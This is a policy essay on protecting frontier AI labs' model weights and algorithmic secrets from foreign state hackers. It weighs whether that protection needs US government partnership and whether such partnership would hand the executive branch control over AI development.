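# Whether Protecting AI Labs from State Hackers Requires Government Partnership and Gives Governments Control

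## What must be protected, from whom, and what government help can mean

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal what these "frontier labs" make. Some people who study the problem, most prominently the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, argue that no company can keep out a determined state without help from its own government's security agencies. Others worry that once those agencies are involved, the officials who guard an AI system may come to decide who uses it and for what. The dispute is mainly American because most of the leading companies are American.

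### Weights and algorithmic secrets

Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its output improves. The final weights are the product of training, and anyone who copies the file containing them and has computers to run the model gets the abilities that the company paid for.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, examines how much a thief could save by stealing a model's weights. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid that expense and pay only to run the model, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief would also need the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its parts, but may be able to work it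 out from the weights.

Most of a company's safeguards don't work on a stolen copy of its model. A company can monitor its customers' requests and cut off those who ask for help with a weapon, but nobody monitors a thief who runs a private copy. The weights do retain the effects of training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can remove them with further training, as Lisa Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights.

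The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, which makes them easier to protect. A company can keep them on a few machines, limit how fast data may leave those machines, and notice a large transfer.

Algorithmic secrets give defenders no such advantage. These are the unpublished methods a lab uses to train better models or run them more cheaply, such as a way of cleaning data, a change to the architecture, or a trick in the later stages of training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that extends the earlier one, reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The methods exist in code, in documents, on screens and in researchers' heads, and some of the most valuable are short. For example, the attention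 mechanism behind nearly all current language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

Stolen weights give a thief an immediate capability that becomes outdated as newer models appear. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made language models into usable assistants. A rival who had obtained it before publication would not have gained a ready-made model, but would have had a lasting advantage in every model it could train.

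Government help would involve different things depending on whether the goal is to protect weights or secrets. Protecting weights means securing a file and the machines that hold it, while protecting secrets means restricting whom the company hires, where employees travel, and what they may tell one another. A government that helps protect secrets is therefore involved in much more of the company's affairs than one that helps protect only weights.

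### Attackers and security levels

Most of this debate uses vocabulary from RAND's 2024 study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier labs and national security officials, and compiled 38 ways to get at a model's weights. The methods fall into nine categories and include exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, tampering with suppliers' products, bribing employees and breaking into buildings. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets.

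RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and hobbyist hackers | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
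| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten professionals, several months; insiders have less skill but start with access | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Budgets understate how much more capable the strongest attackers are. State services have infrastructure built up over decades, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, so one more operation costs them far less than it would cost a newcomer. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind that requires SL5. A lab therefore needs SL5 only if a state puts it near the top of its list of targets.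 Whether that happens depends on how capable the models become.

The definitions are also weaker at the higher levels. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" the attackers in its row, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of those in its own. RAND's experts agreed closely about the bottom two levels but hardly at all about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, in which case SL5 is unachievable even with government help.

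In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would likely take assistance from the national security community. People on both sides cite this judgment, but it is limited evidence because the study covered measures that companies can take themselves and left government action outside its scope. Progress has been slow. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4, though she stressed that no lab had confirmed this. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a cross-industry task force, aims to give labs the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

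A high rating on RAND's scale is no evidence that a company could refuse its own government, because most of the analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government working in secret. RAND does add that companies will have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil, and it lists "military takeover" among its 38 attack methods.

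### A ladder of government involvement

"Government help" can mean anything from a phone call to a takeover, so people can easily argue about it while picturing different things. Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes an unusually concrete American programme in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. It includes most of the levels of help in that range.

The most limited form of government help is warning the labs about threats. Nevo wants US intelligence agencies to report to the labs, regularly and in emergencies, on foreign plans to steal, alter or sabotage AI systems. The agencies would also speed up security clearances, the official permissions to handle secret information, so that key people in the companies could read the classified parts of these reports. Because the information goes from the government to the labs, officials learn little or nothing about the models,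 but they choose who hears what and can withdraw a clearance.

Governments can also offer voluntary technical help. Under Nevo's plan, the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, would share methods for auditing code, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop tools for hardening it. A company can apply the methods itself without showing officials anything, but if it invites government analysts to do the work, they will read its code and any algorithmic secrets in it.

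Testing gives officials deeper access to a lab. Nevo proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises in which the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion, deception of staff and, in some runs, an employee's login. Commercial testers cannot copy some of these techniques, which is the argument for using the agencies. But a team that succeeds will have reached the model's weights and learned how to reach them again. Nevo would also require labs to fix critical flaws quickly, so the exercises would bring obligations as well as help. Governments also test what models can do in dangerous fields, which requires officials to use the models.

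Government vetting gives the state a say over who works at a lab. Nevo proposes that CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates applicants for clearances, design screening for lab employees with sensitive access, and notes that this may require changes to employment law. Running the screening would give the government much more control than designing it, because an agency that grants and revokes permission to work on a model can remove any person from the project. That power would be considerable in this industry. Thiergart said that an extremely high proportion of technical staff are not US citizens, and that the American clearance process is too slow for AI companies. The draft SL5 standard tries to avoid the problem with five tiers of private vetting that the labs would run themselves, but leaves open whether private vetting is good enough against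 the most capable states.

Companies cannot decline binding standards, and officials may demand records, inspect sites and fine or stop a company that falls short. Nevo leaves open whether companies should adopt the SL5 tools by choice, for a reward or under compulsion, and Thiergart suggested rewards such as cheaper electricity for labs that reach a given level. The podcast host Rob Wiblin goes further in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, suggesting that Congress could bar companies from training more powerful models until they have stopped the theft of their weights. The accord that leading AI executives and President Trump signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is much weaker than any of these measures. It recommends internal controls but gives no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing sanctions, as Görgen (2026) points out in *The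 AI “owners” are in and out of control*.

With custody, the state holds the weights or the machines they run on. Nevo argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against the most capable states, and that building one is unlikely without federal support. Under the proposal, the government would own the data centres and public-private partnerships would operate them, following the pattern of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Smaller pilot sites would come first, running models for government clients and serving as emergency sites for any model that proves, after training, too dangerous to leave where it is. The company might keep every legal right in its model under such an arrangement, but it would still need the government's permission to enter the site.

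The most extensive form of government involvement is a government project, in which officials run or direct the development itself, whether or not companies keep formal ownership. Some supporters want this for reasons other than foreign hackers. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving such a dangerous technology with a few very rich men. Adam Thierer opposes government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He treats calls for it as a reflexive response to every major technological revolution, with security as one of many reasons given.

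The order of the rungs is rough. Officials may see less under a binding standard that private auditors check than in a voluntary NSA exercise. A company can also be on several rungs at once, or go straight to custody in an emergency.

### Three kinds of control

Government control over a model can take at least three forms, and a government can have one without the others. A veto over release lets officials keep a model off the market or hold it back until the company meets their conditions. A claim on use lets them run the model for their own purposes, get access ahead of other customers, or decide who else may have it. Direction of development lets them decide what the company trains next and what the resulting model will and won't do.

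Each form of control tends to come from a different part of the ladder of government help. Binding standards can give officials a veto without giving them access to the model. Custody of the weights makes a claim on use easy to enforce, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, which is also why thieves want them. Direction is harder to get through custody because it requires researchers and their methods. A government with custody but no cooperative staff could use the current model for some time but would struggle to build its successor.

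"The government" here mostly means the executive branch. Every agency in Nevo's plan belongs to it, and the White House would coordinate them. The officials who receive the test results, hold the clearance files or guard the building ultimately answer to the president. Congress and the courts can check the executive, but both are slower. Congress can pass a statute, withhold money or demand testimony, but the president may veto its bills, and Wiblin puts the votes needed to override a veto at 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House. Courts act only when somebody brings a case, which is difficult when the facts are classified. A company that partners with "the government" could therefore end up dealing only with the executive branch, mostly in secret.

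### Two claims that can come apart

One claim in this debate is that a company cannot protect its most valuable models from the most capable foreign intelligence services without help from the state's security agencies. The other is that partnership with those agencies transfers some or all of the three powers above to the executive.

Whether a lab needs government partnership and whether that partnership gives the government control are separate questions. Suppose a lab can reach SL5 only with classified warnings and attacks staged by the NSA, gets both, and still decides for itself what to release and to whom. It needed the partnership but kept control. Now suppose a lab could have built a secure facility alone but moved its weights into a federal one because that was cheaper, and a few years later the government wanted a say in which customers it served. That lab lost control through a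 partnership it didn't need.

The answers can also differ by security level and by rung. Almost nobody thinks a company needs the NSA to reach SL2. At SL5, a company might need government help with little beyond staff vetting, which would give officials power over hiring but leave decisions about release and research to the company. A government may also be able to take control by statute or emergency order without a security partnership, in which case a lab that refused help in order to stay independent would lose the protection and still be at risk of government control.

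## The argument that only a government can secure the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for government protection in June 2024. OpenAI had fired him that April after, by his account, he asked outside experts to comment on a safety document that the company considered sensitive. As The New Atlantis recounts in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he then founded an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at practically any intellectual task, and launched it alongside a 165-page series of essays. He knew OpenAI's security from the inside, and his fund gave him a commercial stake in his forecasts.

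The security argument runs through two chapters of the series, "Lock Down the Labs" in *Situational Awareness* and its sequel, *IV. The Project*. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Foreign intelligence services will make advanced AI their first target.
2. A successful theft would wipe out the American lead, along with the spare time that developers need to make the systems safe.
3. Companies lack four things they would need against such an effort: the authority to vet staff intrusively, the threat of prison for leaking, sites guarded like military bases, and the NSA's knowledge of how states attack.
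4. The government has all four.
5. Security against an all-out state effort therefore needs the government and, in the end, a government project.

### How well the premises hold up

In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought China's leaders had not yet grasped what AGI would mean and so had not tried their most extreme methods. He predicted that once they understood, they would spend billions of dollars, assign thousands of people and perhaps send special forces. To show what states can do even in ordinary times, he listed past operations, including the infiltration of an air-gapped nuclear weapons programme and the theft of 22 million US security clearance files. Both targets were governments, so these examples show how strong the attackers are but not that governments can stop them.

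Since then, the evidence of foreign states' interest has grown. In April 2026 Andrew Lohn, a researcher on AI and cybersecurity, testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (Lohn, 2026) describes hacking as one of several ways the Chinese Communist Party acquires American technology, along with buying data from vendors and intercepting it in transit. In October 2026 federal agents arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI on a charge of hiding a recording device in a conference room. FBI director Kash Patel then called the protection of AI secrets "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities", according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. The engineer's lawyer pointed out that prosecutors had charged him only under a recording statute, not with stealing trade secrets or acting for a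 foreign state. This evidence shows that AI is a serious target, but not that it will be the first priority of every intelligence service in the world, as Aschenbrenner claims.

Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself. Whoever stole it could run many copies to design better models, then use those to design even better ones. China could quickly go from well behind the United States to level with it, and both countries would then have reason to skip safety work. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave room for caution, but one or two months would not.

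He was even more worried about algorithmic secrets in the short run. He thought having them was equivalent to having a computing cluster ten or more times larger, and predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026. It's hard to say whether he was right, because such a leak might leave little public trace.

Vetting and the threat of prison are two of the four things companies supposedly lack. For vetting, Aschenbrenner wants security clearances, regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and limits on researchers' freedom to leave. A private employer could do some of this by contract, but has no power to compel it. The threat of prison partly exists already. Aschenbrenner cites the arrest of an engineer who took Google's AI code, and the government brought that case without running Google's security. To strengthen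 that threat, the government would have to treat a lab's methods as state secrets, so that an employee could commit a crime by talking about them even if nobody could show a theft.

The guarded sites would change the labs' business most. Aschenbrenner wants models to be both trained and run in air-gapped data centres with cleared staff, fortifications and an armed-response capability on site. Customers couldn't reach these models over the internet, so the regime fits a model that only a few people use on the premises much better than one that serves millions.

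The knowledge gap looks easier to narrow, because labs can hire experts. Aschenbrenner wrote that private companies don't have the expertise on state attackers, and gave the example of Russian hackers who had recently stolen Microsoft executives' emails. But Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, wrote that the labs were recruiting from the agencies and that OpenAI had reportedly hired from the CIA. Such recruits know how intelligence services work, but they don't bring current secret intelligence or legal powers with them.

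The argument is weakest in its last step, from government help to a government project. In "Lock Down the Labs" Aschenbrenner concludes that security against a top-priority Chinese effort is possible only with government help. In *The Project* he goes further, writing that security is, in some sense, enough by itself to require a government project. But none of the four missing measures obviously requires one. Officials could vet a company's staff, guard its buildings and stage attacks on its systems while the company went on running its own research, much as in Sella Nevo's plan. Aschenbrenner also needs to show either that the measures fail unless one authority runs them together or that the labs will never accept them voluntarily. He supports the first claim with little beyond one expert's opinion and the second with an argument about incentives.

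### The unnamed expert's estimate

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner cites a high-level security expert working in the field, who estimated that even after a complete private crash programme, China would still be likely to succeed in stealing an AGI model's weights if that were its top priority. Reducing the probability to single digits would require, in Aschenbrenner's words, "more or less, a government project".

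Aschenbrenner doesn't identify the expert, say how they reached the figure, or say whether they had a stake in a government project. "Likely" could mean 55% or 95%, so the size of the improvement is unknown. "More or less" a government project might mean federal ownership of the data centres or just a company under very close supervision. The estimate also covers only weights, although Aschenbrenner considered algorithmic secrets the more urgent problem.

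He also doesn't say what period "single digits" covers, which makes a large difference. If the chance of theft is 9% a year and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one theft in five years is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38%, and a government project might be a rather weak defence. If the 9% covers a model's whole useful life, the project might be a strong one.

The direction of the estimate is plausible, since classified warnings and better vetting should make theft harder. Its size is less certain, because RAND's experts agreed so little about defence against the strongest states that a different expert might well have given Aschenbrenner a different answer.

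### What companies could manage alone

Aschenbrenner rates private security more highly than many people who cite him do. He thought the labs were well able to resist ordinary economic espionage by copying the practices of secretive hedge funds or the way Google protects its customers' data.

Aschenbrenner's best example is quantitative trading firms, which make money from mathematical strategies that competitors want. Several people told him that they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet these firms keep their secrets. Many of an AI lab's algorithmic secrets could be explained as quickly, and Aschenbrenner estimated that only dozens of people at a lab need to know how a given breakthrough works in detail. A company could vet those people, separate them from other staff and watch them closely. The comparison suggests that private employers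 can protect knowledge that people carry in their heads. It is weaker evidence that they could protect it from a determined state, because trading firms mostly have to worry about competitors.

He also concedes that the government "does not have a perfect track record on security", and that he can't properly describe what protecting AGI would take because he lacks a security clearance. He refers readers instead to RAND's 2024 study, which leaves out government action and so doesn't test his main conclusion.

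These concessions make the argument depend on how hard a foreign state tries. Aschenbrenner thinks companies could cope with today's ordinary spying if they made the effort, but not with a Chinese operation at full strength. He wants the government involved before such an operation begins because secure data centres take years to build, and a lab that waited would have to choose between stopping its work and carrying on without protection.

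### The project he expected

Aschenbrenner expected the government to act in any case, and described his main claim as more a forecast than a recommendation. He thought that alarm would spread through Washington around 2026 or 2027, possibly after officials discovered Chinese spies inside the labs, and that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028.

In *The Project* he compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private companies that build weapons under government contract, so it would not need to be nationalisation in the usual sense. Cloud computing companies, AI labs and the government might set up a joint venture. The labs would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge into the national effort. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to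 a secure location. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could develop civilian products, as Boeing used its experience with military bombers to build passenger jets.

This would leave more in private hands than the United States allows with nuclear weapons, where companies make parts but the government never lets them possess a finished weapon. Aschenbrenner calls his version "unprecedentedly privatized" by comparison. He also suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, because Congress and even the vice president knew nothing of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

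Aschenbrenner writes, however, that the joint venture would in effect be a project of the national security state, with researchers in a guarded facility and the government managing both safety and military use. That would give the government custody and a good deal of control over what the researchers build, even if the venture were privately owned. Security is only one of his reasons for wanting this. He also thinks the government should manage the safety problems and the international race, and that elected leaders, not company executives, should command so powerful a technology. His two chapters don't really establish that security alone would justify the whole arrangement.

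The forecast still has time to come true. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two presidential directives from June 2026 as a turn towards a "more cautious, custodial stance" after a period of relative freedom for the companies. By October the administration had an unpublished framework that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models. Washington has moved somewhat in the direction Aschenbrenner expected, but licensing models is a much smaller step than merging the labs that make them.

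### Why a lab may spend too little on security

Aschenbrenner calls lab security a tragedy of the commons, in which individually sensible choices leave the whole group worse off. A security measure that slows one lab by 10% might make it fall behind its competitors. If every American lab accepted the measure, the country would still progress at 90% of its current rate and keep that progress as a lead over China. Without it, he argues, China steals everything and the lead is zero. This comparison overstates the benefit of security by assuming that the measures work perfectly and that unprotected secrets leak at once, but the basic argument doesn't depend on such extreme assumptions.

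Suppose, hypothetically, that a security programme costs a lab $1 billion. It reduces expected losses from theft by $0.5 billion for the lab and by $20 billion for the rest of the country, because a foreign army or a terrorist group could use a stolen model against people who never dealt with the lab. The lab doesn't buy the programme because it would lose $0.5 billion by doing so, even though the country as a whole, including the lab, would gain $19.5 billion after paying for it.

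A subsidy or a mandate could fix this. If the government pays the lab $0.6 billion towards the programme, the lab comes out $0.1 billion ahead and the rest of the country is still $19.4 billion better off. Under a mandate, the lab would bear the whole cost and lose $0.5 billion, but it would not fall behind its American competitors because they would face the same rule. Either way, somebody has to check that the lab did the work, which might require inspectors with considerable access, but the lab would keep its weights and its machines.

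The case for government custody depends on a different premise, that a government facility would protect the model better than any programme a company could run. Suppose the best company programme would reduce the country's expected losses by only $8 billion, while a government facility would eliminate the full $20 billion. The extra $12 billion would be a reason to consider the facility, weighed against the cost of building it and any harm officials might do with the model inside. But the incentive argument doesn't establish that this gap exists, because a lab's reluctance to spend money on security isn't evidence that the spending wouldn't work.

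Aschenbrenner objects to relying on regulation because he fears it would be too slow for a period when the situation changes every week and somebody has to make hard decisions on ambiguous evidence. This is a reason to give some authority the power to act quickly, for instance by ordering a pause in training, but not a reason for that authority to hold the weights.

There is some evidence that labs behave as the argument predicts. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told reporters that staff had complained about security since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Some left talks with company leaders thinking that the leaders cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice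 velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports a blunter explanation from another former OpenAI researcher. He thought the company's leaders expected at most a mild penalty for bad security, but would lose their power and their chance at glory if better security made them fall behind. He stressed that he was guessing and had no direct knowledge of their thinking.

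However, a lab will sometimes improve its security even when doing so puts it at a competitive disadvantage. One person told The Indian Express that an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. In November, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next advanced model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident caused the delay, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on his proposals. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported.

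Amodei did not think these voluntary choices were enough. He argued that a single company backing out of its commitments could put the public at risk, and he asked Congress for federal minimum requirements. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, and the government could block the training or use of a model if its safeguards were too weak for its abilities. Amodei's complaint about incentives is much the same as Aschenbrenner's, but he proposed binding rules in response. Companies would keep their models, but the government would gain a veto over them.

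### What later proposals asked for

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* gave official backing to the idea of a government AI project. All 12 commissioners approved the report, whose first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Under this plan, the executive branch would get broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defense secretary would also give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the Pentagon's system for deciding which orders suppliers must fill first.

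People often mention this recommendation alongside the case for securing the labs, but the commissioners' aim was to win a race. They proposed money, contracts and priority access to supplies, but no security measures such as protection against spies, security rules or custody of the weights. Contracts on that scale would surely give the government influence over the companies, but the recommendation does not settle who would hold the finished system.

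The security argument is at the centre of the April 2025 report by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security. Over 12 months they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers and special forces operators. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, and report that insiders said foreign states regularly steal leading models' weights. These claims come largely from anonymous people, and an employee's belief that spies are inside a lab is weaker evidence than a forensic investigation.

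Harris and Harris ask for a large new data centre, designed from the start to be secure, as part of a national project that would also disrupt similar efforts abroad. Of the proposals that followed Aschenbrenner's, this comes closest to government custody of the models, because the most important ones would sit in a facility built to the government's security needs. But Harris and Harris also list steps the country could take without a full project, and they raise nationalisation and government contracts as alternative ways to organise one. They admit that a national project would not be secure just because the government ran it. American data centres depend on Chinese components, which could bring hidden means of spying or sabotage into a new facility from the start.

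That August, Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has criticised excessive government secrecy, drew on the Gladstone findings in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks. Arnold (2025) writes that a full Manhattan-style programme "may not be necessary" and prefers binding rules that get stricter as models become more dangerous. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would have to disclose information and carry out safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for their weights and new algorithms. For high-risk models, companies would need data centres that the government audits and staff with federal clearances. The government would share the cost.

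Arnold's plan stops short of government custody because it leaves the machines with the companies. It would still give officials a great deal of power, because he wants a new classification system that treats high-risk models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Under ordinary secrecy rules, the government decides who may see such material, so a company could own its model and run its own data centre but still need official permission to tell its own engineers how the model works. As a first step, he backs a much milder form of assistance, a bill under which the NSA's AI Security Center would write a security guide for AI developers.

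The Gladstone report and Arnold's article add little independent support for Aschenbrenner's conclusion. The Gladstone report discusses his essays at length, and Arnold takes most of his examples of weak security from that report. Arnold also repeats the investor Marc Andreessen's comparison of the labs to Swiss cheese, which Aschenbrenner had quoted. All three agree that the labs are badly protected, but they rely on overlapping testimony. Arnold accepts nearly all of this testimony but doubts that it calls for a government project.

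By late 2026 the argument had entered legal debates about presidential power. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026), published on the legal website Just Security on 30 November, argued that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility and not as "a private business decision". That position goes further than voluntary assistance, because a company that can turn down help still makes the decision itself. It fits best with binding requirements, but it does not imply custody, since a government can take responsibility for something's safety without taking possession of it, as it does with civilian aircraft.

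## The argument that protection transfers control to the executive branch

Critics of a government AI project can accept nearly everything Aschenbrenner says about lab security and foreign spies and still fear what happens once American agencies have shut the spies out. An agency that protects a model has to decide who may come near it, and the agency answers to the president. If its officials also come to decide who uses the model, the president gains control of a very powerful technology through what began as a security programme, perhaps without Congress voting on it.

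Aschenbrenner said in a June 2024 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, that intelligence agencies would at the very least need to run the labs' security, and added, "They're already controlling access to everything." He was arguing that the government would be heavily involved even if the labs stayed private, but critics can read the remark as a warning about government control. However, he was describing agencies that run a lab's security themselves, and much of the help a government can offer doesn't go that far. Whether more limited help would also give officials control depends on how they would gain that control.

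### How protection could turn into control

The government gains much more power if employees need a clearance to work on the model itself, as both Aschenbrenner and Arnold propose for the most dangerous systems, than if they need one only to read classified warnings. Someone who loses a clearance needed only for warnings misses some briefings. If the work itself requires a clearance, officials can remove a researcher by revoking it, and the researcher would struggle to fight the decision. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance.

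Mandatory clearances would let officials influence the direction of AI development by removing people who object to it. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, after a hearing that dwelt on his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The Energy Department vacated the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death, because the process had been flawed. Clearances wouldn't entitle officials to run a lab's model or block its release, but the power to remove people could matter a great deal where only a few dozen understand a method.

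Classification would go further, because it determines who may talk about the work. An employee who tells a reporter that someone is misusing a model already risks being fired and sued, and would also risk prison if the details were classified. A company challenging an order in court might be unable to use its best evidence, because the government can invoke the state-secrets privilege. The privilege lets a judge exclude material whose disclosure would damage national security, and invoking it sometimes ends the case. Classified warnings don't have these effects on their own, since they cover what the government knows about attackers, not the lab's work. Only binding rules like Arnold's, or a government project, would turn the lab's own models and methods into state secrets. The government could then in effect veto a release, because a company can't sell a state secret to the public, and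 all the government's other powers would be harder to contest.

Existing whistleblower protections may not fill the gap. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the United States should have such a project, but suggests ways to make one less dangerous. One is to loosen a 2013 legal standard that requires a disclosure to concern a "substantial and specific danger", so that the law also protects people who reasonably believe that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. This would particularly help AI researchers, who may have good reason to think a model is dangerous long before they can say exactly what it will do.

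Guarding a site gives the government more direct control over how a model is used, because officials with custody can run the model and keep its owners out. The company could ask a judge to enforce its legal rights, but the agency could keep using the machines in the meantime.

It's less obvious how much control the government would gain from a company's dependence on an agency. Suppose the NSA's warnings and test attacks reduce a lab's expected losses from theft by $2 billion a year. If the agency threatens to stop, the lab would do better to accept any demand that costs it less than that, which might well include giving officials early access to a new model. Officials could gain this leverage through only the mildest forms of government involvement, warnings and testing, and could use it to get any of the three kinds of control, depending on what they ask for.

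But the threat may not be credible. If ending the help would also raise the rest of the country's expected losses by $20 billion, the agency would have a strong reason not to do it, and the lab would know that. Officials who want to punish a lab have better methods. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for certain purposes in 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Control Plane's newsletter issue *AI Is Already a National Security Concern* (2026) suggested that the designation may have been meant to intimidate other labs. That motive is a guess, and the dispute was over a customer's terms of use, so it is weak evidence about whether a lab can safely accept help with security.

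### One project or several

The most developed version of the critics' case concerns a government project that replaces all the competing labs. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that merging the labs would concentrate power in several ways.

The merged project would have more computing power and more researchers than any single lab has now, and it would have no rivals. Competing labs have the expertise to notice when another lab is doing something wrong and a commercial reason to say so. They also have to sell their best systems or lose customers to a competitor that does, which gives the rest of society access to roughly the same technology. A single project could keep its best model to itself for years without losing business.

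Forethought also argues that the government will work closely with AI developers however many there are, but that the president can be much more involved in one project than in five. A merged project would therefore be less independent of the White House, and it would also gain access to the state's other resources. The merger would give the executive all three kinds of control, because the same officials could direct the research, use the results and decide what to release.

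Congress could try to prevent the problem by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, or by forbidding the project to buy media companies and lobby politicians. Forethought thinks such rules would be weaker than real competition because a later government could reverse them, whereas a company that has to sell its product to survive can't change course so easily. Forethought also says it has seen no convincing answer to the question of what would stop a project from ignoring its own checks once it had become powerful enough.

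But rivals restrain each other only while they are fairly evenly matched, and Aschenbrenner told the Dwarkesh Podcast that with a six-month lead there might be only two or three serious contenders. Labs could also be less independent than they look if the same agency vetted all their staff and the same officials classified all their work. Employees of one lab might then be unable to expose what they knew about another. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case for worrying about a single project, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

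Forethought also disputes that security requires merging the labs into a single project. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help in defending them, so its weights would probably be harder to steal. But it would also be a more tempting target, so foreign states might attack it earlier and with more effort. If it grew much larger than the labs it replaced, it would also have more employees to bribe and more buildings to break into. Forethought concludes that the net effect on theft is unclear, and expects that the government could provide strong security for several projects or require them to have it.

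Much depends on this last expectation. The note disclaims expertise in security and lists the expectation among the main ways its conclusions could be wrong. If the government can protect one site, but not four, against the strongest states, the country has to choose between secure weights and competing labs. If it can protect all four, Aschenbrenner's security argument gives no reason to merge the labs.

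Forethought's 2024 note says it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, and offers "probably net bad" only as a best guess. Forethought's later piece, *An international project to develop AGI*, tentatively favours a single project run by several countries, though the concentration of power is one of its main reservations. Neither piece opposes government help with security. The 2024 note relies on such help to make a world with several labs safe enough, so citing it against any partnership with the security agencies overstates its argument.

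### Fewer people who can refuse

Governments control armies and police forces that could seriously harm their own citizens. One reason they mostly don't is that a leader who wants to break the law needs help from many people, some of whom may refuse or tell a journalist. *Liberty by Design*, a book-length argument about AI and government, calls such obstacles implicit guardrails and warns that automation could remove them.

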